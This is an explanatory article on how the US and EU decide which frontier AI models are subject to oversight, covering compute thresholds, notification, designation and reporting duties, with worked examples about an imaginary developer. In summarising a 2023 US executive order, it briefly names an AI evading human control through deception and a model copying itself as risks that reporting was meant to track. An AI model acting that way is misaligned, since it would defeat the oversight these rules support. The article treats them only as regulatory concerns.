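# Notification and designation: how governments decide which AI models are subject to oversight

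## How a government decides which AI models a rule covers

Notification and designation are procedures governments use to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models an oversight rule covers. These are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose models, able to write prose, software and much else, that are among the most capable of their time. Only a few companies build them, and rules on frontier models mostly don't apply to the rest of the industry. Each rule therefore has to define which models it covers, and somebody has to decide whether a given model fits the definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the design problem, to a first approximation, as working out which entities must comply with which obligations.

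Deciding which AI models a rule covers involves a question of fact and a question of authority, which people often confuse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal definitions of general-purpose AI by how they bring systems into scope. The mechanisms it lists include numerical thresholds, such as training compute, and formal designation by a public authority. A definition can combine the two, because a threshold concerns a fact about the model, and an official who designates a model still needs some fact to go on. Lawyers call the fact that brings a model or company under a rule the trigger.

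### Compute, capability and company size

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would have to run for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

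The case for using compute as a trigger is largely practical. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training, and that outside parties such as cloud providers can check it. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for danger, so they want regulators to use it as a first filter and determine the necessary safeguards by other means.

Measured capability is closer than compute to what regulators worry about. Under this approach, a rule covers a model if tests show that it can do certain things, such as break into computer networks. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes this approach. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber skills and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered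 frontier model". However, capability is harder to measure than compute, a trade-off that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses, and a model can't be tested until it exists. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. Its legal criterion is capability that matches or exceeds that of the most advanced models, but it presumes that any model above the compute threshold meets this criterion. The presumption is rebuttable, so a developer may try to show that its model is an exception.

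A rule can also cover companies rather than individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording for a statute that would cover any developer who spent more than $1 billion on frontier-type AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes far more slowly than the models do, and that generalist legislators can follow it more easily. Nobody would have to classify individual models to know whom the law covers, and an accountant could do most of the checking once a year.

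### Calculating compute before training

For a large language model of the ordinary dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a short formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

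Suppose that an imaginary developer, Larkspur, plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Then:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimated training compute of Larkspur's model is well above a threshold of 10^25 and well below one of 10^26. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error margin of 30 percent in such estimates, which would put the model between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

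The Commission also accepts a calculation based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. If Larkspur rents 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and they achieve half that peak, the run will last about 53 days.

Larkspur knows all of these quantities before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and assemble the data. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their total before the main training run begins. Larkspur might publish the parameter count but keep the number of tokens secret for commercial reasons. An outsider who guessed four trillion tokens would then calculate 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model falls just short of the EU threshold.

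Sources disagree about which computation should count toward a model's total. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine it by other methods. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes the refinement and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because in 2024 the later stages usually added around 1 percent. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates that the later stages made up 10 to 20 percent of the total, a share expected to grow. The choice makes no difference for Larkspur, but it would for a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and a fifth of its total compute in later stages. That model's full count is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it crosses the EU threshold only if the later stages are included.

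### Four ways to establish coverage

Under **self-classification**, the developer acts first and decides whether the rule applies. It checks its own model or financial accounts against the legal definition and complies if the definition fits. It can do this as soon as it knows the relevant fact, which for compute means before training. If Larkspur works under a law with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, an engineer calculates the training compute and someone files a memo. Training then goes ahead without any official hearing of it, which is the correct outcome under this approach.

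Some definitions take more judgement than this. Developers must decide for themselves whether a model belongs to the EU's broader class of general-purpose models, which carries lighter duties. The Commission's indicative test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Yet in one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the class because it does just one narrow task. If a developer classifies a model wrongly, the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts.

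The law still binds a developer that meets the definition but does nothing. The developer is in breach from the day the duties apply, but the state may not find out until an employee talks or something goes wrong.

Under **notification**, the developer still does the calculation first, but it must also tell the state when a model meets the trigger or is going to. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, Larkspur would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which in practice means around the time it settles the training plan. It would state its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. A model that meets the threshold is covered automatically, so officials make a decision only if the developer disputes the result. If Larkspur fails to notify the Commission, its model is still covered, and the Commission can fine it for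 the failure as a separate offence.

In a **request for determination**, a developer asks the government to decide whether a rule covers its model. Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask the federal government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. A request would be of little use under a compute threshold, because Larkspur could do the calculation itself. It is useful when the developer cannot run the test, as with a classified benchmark, which nobody outside the government can run. Larkspur would probably ask late in training or soon after, once there is a working model to examine. If it never asks, this procedure leaves the model's status undecided.

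In **designation**, the state decides that a named model or company is covered, either on its own initiative or after someone draws its attention to the case. In the EU, a formal alert from a scientific panel may lead the Commission to designate a model that never reached the compute threshold. In the United States, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence, makes the determination under the 2026 order. Officials can designate a model whenever they know enough about it, even long after release. For example, Larkspur might receive a letter designating its model after selling it for half a year.

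Under self-classification and notification, a model above a statutory threshold is covered even if nobody acts, whereas a model that awaits designation stays outside the rule, however dangerous it may be, until an official designates it. In EU law, duties based on the compute threshold start when the model meets it, while duties based on the Commission's own assessment of equivalent capability or impact start when the developer hears of the decision. A state that relies on designation alone therefore needs staff who keep looking for models. With automatic coverage it can manage with fewer, provided that it trusts developers to count compute honestly or can punish those who do not.

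### Coverage, duties and permission

What a developer must do once its model is covered depends on the rule. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under Executive Order 14409, designation alone creates no duties. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, under a voluntary framework. They can decline to give this access, but they cannot decline the designation. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, as saying that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

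A trigger has to be more accurate when coverage brings heavier obligations. If coverage means only sending a letter and answering questions, a rough proxy such as compute will do, because including a few harmless models does little harm. Including them does more harm when coverage means months of testing. To limit this problem, Heim and Koessler would use a simple test as a first filter to decide which models get a closer look, and a better test to decide which obligations apply.

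Requiring a developer to tell the state about a model is also different from requiring it to wait for permission. Under a notice rule, the developer informs the state and may carry on, and an official who wants to stop the release has to find a legal power to do so. Under licensing, also called preclearance, the developer may not release the model until the state approves. If the state does not reply, Larkspur can proceed under a notice rule but not under a licensing rule. A notice rule with a compulsory waiting period would fall between the two, since it delays release without requiring approval.

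The EU system relies on notice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the AI Act does not require a regulator's approval before an AI system goes on the market. Under Executive Order 14409, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Other proposals would require licensing, and some would apply it at an earlier stage than release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a regime in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems.

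The order's legal form may not settle whether it creates a licensing system, though. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the arrangement licensing although it is officially not a licensing system. He notes that the administration had still not published its framework in October 2026, and that it was unclear which models it covered. A voluntary procedure can work much like a licence if companies believe that releasing a model without the government's approval will seriously harm them, and the text of the order does not show whether they believe this.

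### What the developer knows and what the state knows

The choice of procedure reflects an information gap between developers and governments. A developer knows its model's size, training data, test results and release date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that, until recently, governments learned of new frontier models only when they were publicly announced, unless a company chose to tell them earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan find it disturbing that the public relies on large developers for knowledge of the risks, and they expect this to continue even under robust regulation. Developers' own knowledge is also limited. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, during training, a model's dangerous capabilities are hard to pin down and sometimes fundamentally indeterminate.

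The government may know things that the developer does not. Suppose an intelligence agency has learned that the control software in many power stations has a certain kind of flaw, and that a hostile group is searching for it. Larkspur's engineers test their model on public hacking exercises, see a middling score on that kind of flaw, and are not concerned. The agency would be concerned, but it cannot explain why without revealing the flaw. This is the best argument for a classified benchmark, and it is also why a developer may be unable to predict how its model will score on one.

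Self-classification relies only on what the developer knows. Notification gives the state some of that knowledge early and in a standard form. If the developer requests a determination, the decision about that model can draw on what both sides know. Designation lets officials act on what only they know, but it does not give them access to the model. In August 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was seeking that access through a voluntary testing programme, and that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. If a developer does not take part, the NSA can still test the model once it is on public sale, but by then the people the agency worries about can buy it too.

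## The 2023 US executive order: reporting of large training runs

The US federal government began to require reports on large training runs under *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gives tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports from private companies within 90 days.

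### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined such a model as one that works across a wide range of contexts, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

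A developer can't easily tell whether a model it has not yet trained will meet that definition. The Secretary therefore had to set measurable technical conditions, and until she did, the order applied interim thresholds:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for computing clusters (large groups of linked machines), a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, with the machines in one data centre and connections between them faster than 100 gigabits a second.

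The imaginary developer Larkspur would have had nothing to report. Its planned model needs only about a third of the general threshold, and its cluster is also too small. Its 16,000 H100 chips have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, and it would need roughly 101,000 of them to reach the cluster threshold. But if Larkspur used the same chips at half their peak to train a model on DNA sequences, it would pass the biological threshold in about three and a half hours.

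A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run the model) and how it protected them. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws by acting as adversaries, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.

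The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to include results only for tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

The duty to report computing clusters was broader in one respect, since it covered individuals and organisations of any kind. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, which gave officials a way to check what developers told them. A cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at its theoretical peak, so officials would have reason to question a developer that had exclusive use of one for several months but reported no large training run.

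### The Defense Production Act

A president generally needs a statute's authority to impose a duty on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law from 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order used only the Act's Title VII power to gather information. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes this from the Title I power to compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts.

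The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, set out the legal argument in the Federal Register (2024). The Act allows the president to obtain information and require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer it. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that more capable models could improve their products. It concluded that the government needed to know how many companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. It argued that the government also needed safety test results because adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons.

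Republicans disputed this use of the Act from the start. In December 2023, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee called it inconsistent and concerning, as Axios reported in *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Twenty states then signed a protest letter, which the Utah Attorney General described as an objection to central government control over a technology the private sector is developing.

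Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the fullest version of the argument at a March 2024 hearing, transcribed in *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). He argued that the Act addresses threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs for defence. He said there was no such threat because the United States led the world in AI, and that reports would not increase production anyway. He added that the Act could not be used to bypass Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI.

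Chilson's points about supply would be stronger if Biden had used the Act to direct production. The Act's passage on industry studies does not mention a shortage, and a study can find that capacity is ample. The government's case looks weaker on the question of purpose. Asking how many companies can train a large model is plainly a study of industrial capacity, but asking whether a model would help terrorists make a biological weapon is closer to safety regulation. BIS connected the two by saying that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who have these models, which is a plausible but very broad reading. Chilson complained that the order offered no limiting principle, and Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, worried that the same justification would support demands for secret plans in any emerging technology.

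The order's defenders at the hearing talked mostly about Congress. Representative Gerald Connolly said legislators had failed to act on an urgent subject, leaving a vacuum for the president to fill. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution made a similar point about the Defense Production Act itself. These arguments explain why a president might want the power, but they don't show that the Act grants it.

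No court appears to have settled the question. A conservative advocacy group sued in January 2024, but it did not ask the court to strike down the reporting duty. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) describes a freedom-of-information case seeking records that would explain why the administration had invoked emergency powers.

### From a survey to quarterly reports

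BIS began with a survey, a tool it already used for other industries. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory questionnaire to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note of the same date, reports Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's remarks that the administration was preparing to use the Act in this way.

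In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule. The law firm Skadden, in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), identifies the main legal change as an amendment to BIS's industry survey regulations that would require continuing, periodic reports. A company's duty under a survey ends once it responds, but under the proposed rule a developer would have to keep reporting for as long as it trained models above the threshold.

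A training run of more than 10^26 operations would require a report, as would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second. BIS raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. The rule would apply to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone located in the United States.

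The procedure had several steps:

1. Each quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July or October, the company would email BIS to list any such activities planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send questions on the topics in the order, along with anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. If BIS wanted something clarified, it would have seven days, with the option of asking for more time.
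4. A company whose qualifying activities had ended would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. After that it could stop until it had something new to report.

Suppose that in April Larkspur is planning to start training a much larger model, of 2 × 10^26 operations, in August. It would have to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due by the end of that month, two months before training began. But Larkspur might instead decide on the run on 20 April and start it on 1 May, using 100,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed. Training would take about 47 days and finish in mid-June, but the first notice would not be due until 15 July. Few developers could arrange a run of that size so quickly, but a quarterly reporting schedule would allow it.

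BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. All of them were well-resourced technology companies, and the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The estimate is strangely wide for an agency that had sent out a mandatory survey eight months earlier, though the Act's confidentiality rules may explain some of the vagueness. BIS put the total work for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

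### Objections in the public comments

Industry groups mostly objected to the frequency of the reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports. SIIA, a software trade association, supported the order's aims in its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024) but warned of significant operational burdens. On BIS's figures, the burden looks small compared with the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations, although the open-ended list of questions made the true figure hard to predict. Annual reports would have saved companies work but reduced the rule's main benefit, because a developer can plan, train and release a model within a year.

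The definition of training was a more serious problem. The order's threshold applied to the compute used to train a model, while the proposed rule applied to a "training run", which BIS defined as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition included both pre-training and later refinement, but it did not specify whether a developer should add together the compute used for each. This would matter for a model that passed the threshold only when the two were combined. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the definition unclear in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) and asked BIS to list the activities that would not count.

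CCIA also wanted companies with no new developments to be able to confirm that an earlier report was still accurate, without resubmitting the details. BIS had promised something similar in its introduction to the rule, but the draft regulation offered a short confirmation only to companies with no qualifying activities.

Other critics objected to the compute threshold or to the rule as a whole. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) argued that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it a misuse of emergency powers that would require reporting indefinitely and put proprietary information at risk.

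The worry about secrecy had some merit, even for people who otherwise accepted the rule. A file showing where the largest clusters are and how each company protects its weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the Act's limits on disclosure by officials would not prevent hackers from stealing it. At the March hearing, Mace cited a Brookings fellow's warning that the order would create a "target list" for adversaries, and noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's own email account the year before. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

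### Rescission, and what notice had provided

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Companies had filed reports by then, but apparently only in response to the survey. In its 2024 notice, BIS wrote that it had collected information through the survey and referred to companies that had completed it, but did not say how many there were or name them.

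The quarterly rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA, a tracker of AI legislation, lists it as a proposal that BIS has not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but the entry relies on a copy from November 2024. No final rule appears to have followed in the two months before the order was rescinded. The 10^26 figure outlasted the order because legislators later used it in state statutes.

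The rescission did not repeal the Defense Production Act. BIS's authority to run surveys came from a 2012 executive order, so a later administration could in principle send AI developers another questionnaire without new legislation, if Congress keeps the Act in force. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the Act's latest extension ran through that September.

While the reporting duty lasted, it gave officials information about training that they would otherwise have had only if companies volunteered it. They could ask about a model before it existed, and about the security of its weights while there was still time to improve it. But the survey covered only one point in time, and the rule that would have kept the information up to date never took effect. Officials also depended on the companies' own accounts. The Act would have allowed them to inspect premises and take sworn testimony,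 but BIS proposed to rely on emails and written answers.

Section 4.2 was purely a notice rule and gave the government no power to delay a training run or a release. If a company's test results had alarmed officials, they could have asked more questions or tried to persuade the company to wait. At the hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said that innovators would have to seek the government's permission and submit to government-run red teaming, but Section 4.2 required neither. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls Biden's requirements small compared with the control over releases that the Trump administration assembled around Executive Order 14409.

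## The EU AI Act: notification by developers, with designation in reserve

The European Union put its notice duty in a statute, so a new leader cannot cancel it on the first day in office, as happened in Washington. Since 2 August 2025, a company developing a general-purpose model for the EU market has had to tell the European Commission if it expects to train the model with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's AI Office receives the notices and supervises the companies. The Commission can also designate a model itself, so it can cover models that fall below the compute threshold or that developers never reported.

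Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out the procedure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these two articles. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages reproduce the text in force on 27 July 2026 and mark no amendments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, also shows no changes to them. It does show changes to Article 56 concerning who assesses the codes of practice that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance.

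### The capability test and the presumption

A model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has what Article 51 calls "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to specify how to measure capability. It had not done so when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, so classification depended almost entirely on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

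The European Commission reads the capability test as relative and expects the required level of capability to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same unless someone changes it.

The duty to notify, as the Commission reads it, is also narrower than the capability test. Article 52 requires notice of any model that meets the capability condition, but until the Commission adopts further tests, it recognises only two triggers for notice: passing 10^25 operations, and making a large enough modification to a model already in the category. If a developer found a much more efficient training method and matched the best models in the world with 8 × 10^24 operations, its model would appear to meet the legal definition, but on the Commission's reading the developer would not have to report it. Officials would have to learn of the model some other way and designate it.

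The duty applies to developers anywhere in the world if their model will be offered on the EU market, whether as a paid service, a free download or part of a chatbot. A developer can avoid the duty by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider, the Act's term for whoever must comply. Keeping a model in-house is a less certain way to avoid the duty, because the Commission also treats a model as on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for others.

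### When a developer knows

Developers must give notice within two weeks after a model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger causes most of the practical difficulty. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers can know before training ends that a model will meet the condition because they allocate computing resources in advance.

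The European Commission moves the date earlier still by asking developers for an estimate before the main training run. They should notify it if they can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. This leaves some doubt about when a developer first knows that its model will pass. A company might have board approval for a model but no chips, or chips but no decision about how long to train. The preamble emphasizes allocating resources, which suggests counting from when the developer commits hardware to a particular run, but a cautious developer would count from its first serious estimate.

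A developer whose estimate falls below 10^25 operations must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in development or use. The Commission treats any changes the developer makes after the main training run begins, including updates after release, as part of the same model's life. A company that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it over the following year will therefore have to notify the Commission after the release.

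Early notice lets the AI Office prepare for a model and start talking to its developer. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for open-source releases, because safeguards may be harder to put in place once anyone can download the model.

### What goes into the total

The earlier formula gives most of the figure. The rest depends on what the developer includes. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some large exceptions.

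If a developer generates private synthetic data (text that another model writes for use in training), it must count the compute used to generate all of it, including what it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during refinement. Every operation counts the same, regardless of numerical precision.

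The exception most likely to matter is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger parent model. The developer does not count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose Larkspur uses its 400-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. It then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including these, for another 6.3 × 10^24. The total is about 7.1 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the parent took 3.6 × 10^25 to train. The smaller model may not match the best available, but its compute total is a weaker guide to its abilities than it would be for a model trained from scratch.

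The permitted error of 30 percent also makes the threshold less precise. A developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 when the true figure was nearly 1.2 × 10^25, and discover the error only as training went on.

### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others have built, and most of them don't have to notify the Commission. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original is in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the company that modified it must notify. The reasoning is that the original developer can't be expected to foresee the risks of such a large change.

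Companies often don't publish their training compute, so the Commission added a fallback for those who modify systemic-risk models. If they cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, they use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Under this rule, the same work on the same model can lead to different duties depending on what the supplier discloses. Suppose a company called Tansy spends 5 × 10^24 operations adapting Larkspur's model. A third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^25, so if Tansy knows Larkspur's figure, it is well below the threshold and has no duty to notify. If Larkspur keeps the figure secret and Tansy can't estimate it, the lower fallback threshold applies, and Tansy becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might be large enough for the rule to apply, and described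 it as mainly forward-looking.

### Arguing against the classification

A developer that has to notify the European Commission may argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model won't be among the most advanced. The developer has to support this with whatever evidence it has of the model's capabilities, such as forecasts of benchmark scores if the model hasn't been trained yet. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the amount of training data and the tools the model will use.

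The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A developer should therefore find it easier to make the case for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than Larkspur would for its model at 3.6 × 10^25, even if both models are far behind the most advanced ones.

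The developer could instead concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission has ruled out the obvious argument, that the developer has made the model safe. It treats safeguards as a way to carry out the duties, not as a reason to exempt a model from the category. Other arguments on this ground seem unlikely to succeed often. Overall, the developer most likely to succeed may be one with a large model whose abilities are uneven, such as a video generator that can't write code or reason about chemistry. It could argue that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models.

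Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of its decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to protection for other companies' secrets. It must then give reasons for the rejection. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and filing arguments does not suspend the developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that if the arguments are rejected, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when the developer learns of the decision. Even a developer confident that its arguments will be accepted therefore has to comply in the meantime or risk a penalty.

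Even after a successful rebuttal, the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially, for instance if the finished model performs much better than forecast, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

### Designation, reassessment and the public list

The Commission can designate a model on two grounds. The first is that the developer failed to notify the Commission of a model that met the condition. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the developer gains no legal advantage by not notifying. The second is that the Commission judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the Commission does not backdate the duties.

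Annex XIII lists the criteria for the second kind of designation. In the Act as adopted in 2024, these are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
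- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a passing score. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, explains that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks, for example through its reach. On that reading, the Commission could designate a fairly ordinary model because very many people depend on it.

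The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the panel as a new body of 60 independent experts. After an alert, the Commission "may" designate the model but does not have to.

A developer must wait at least six months after this kind of designation before asking for reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission may then decide to reassess. If it keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Because the reasons must be new, this procedure does not help a developer who thinks the designation was wrong from the start. That developer would have to go to the EU courts, as online platforms have done over designations under other laws.

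Article 52 offers reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A developer whose model entered the category by passing 10^25 operations can present arguments with its notification, but the article gives it no procedure for arguing later that the model is no longer among the most advanced. This is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on the most advanced models at the time.

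The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published one. No notification, rebuttal or designation appears to be public either.

Developers may still have notified the Commission. It expected those who had trained or were planning qualifying models for release after 2 August 2025 to notify it by the middle of that month. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs them to a confidential document system called EU SEND, so outsiders would not see the filings. Without a list, a researcher can't check whether a company has notified a given model. Tansy may also have no official way to find out which fallback threshold applies to modifying a model. The threshold is a hundred times lower if the original model is outside the systemic-risk category.

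### A model from plan to decision

Suppose Larkspur plans its 3.6 × 10^25 model for 2027, using the 16,000 chips described earlier. The dates of the Commission's letters below are invented, because the law doesn't fix them.

- **1 March 2027:** Larkspur commits the chips and estimates its total compute. It now knows that the model will pass the threshold.
- **15 March:** The two weeks end. Larkspur sends its notice with forecast benchmark scores, arguing that the model will be well behind the leaders.
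- **1 April:** Training begins. Larkspur does not need to wait for a reply.
- **15 April:** The running total passes 10^25. The systemic-risk duties now apply, although the Commission hasn't answered the arguments.
- **23 May:** Training ends, and the model scores somewhat better than Larkspur forecast.
- **14 June:** The Commission sends a draft rejection. Larkspur responds and asks for access to the file.
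- **19 July:** The Commission rejects the arguments. Larkspur's duties continue as before.
- **1 September:** Larkspur releases the model in the EU. It needs no approval, but it must have assessed and reduced the risks.

If the Commission had accepted the arguments on 19 July, the extra duties would have ended that day, after about three months. Suppose the model then became very popular, the scientific panel sent an alert, and the Commission designated it on 1 December. The duties would resume when Larkspur received that decision, and Larkspur could first ask for reassessment on 1 June 2028.

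### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could classify models but could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A developer that fails to notify faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkspur, with a turnover of perhaps €300 million, could be fined up to €15 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

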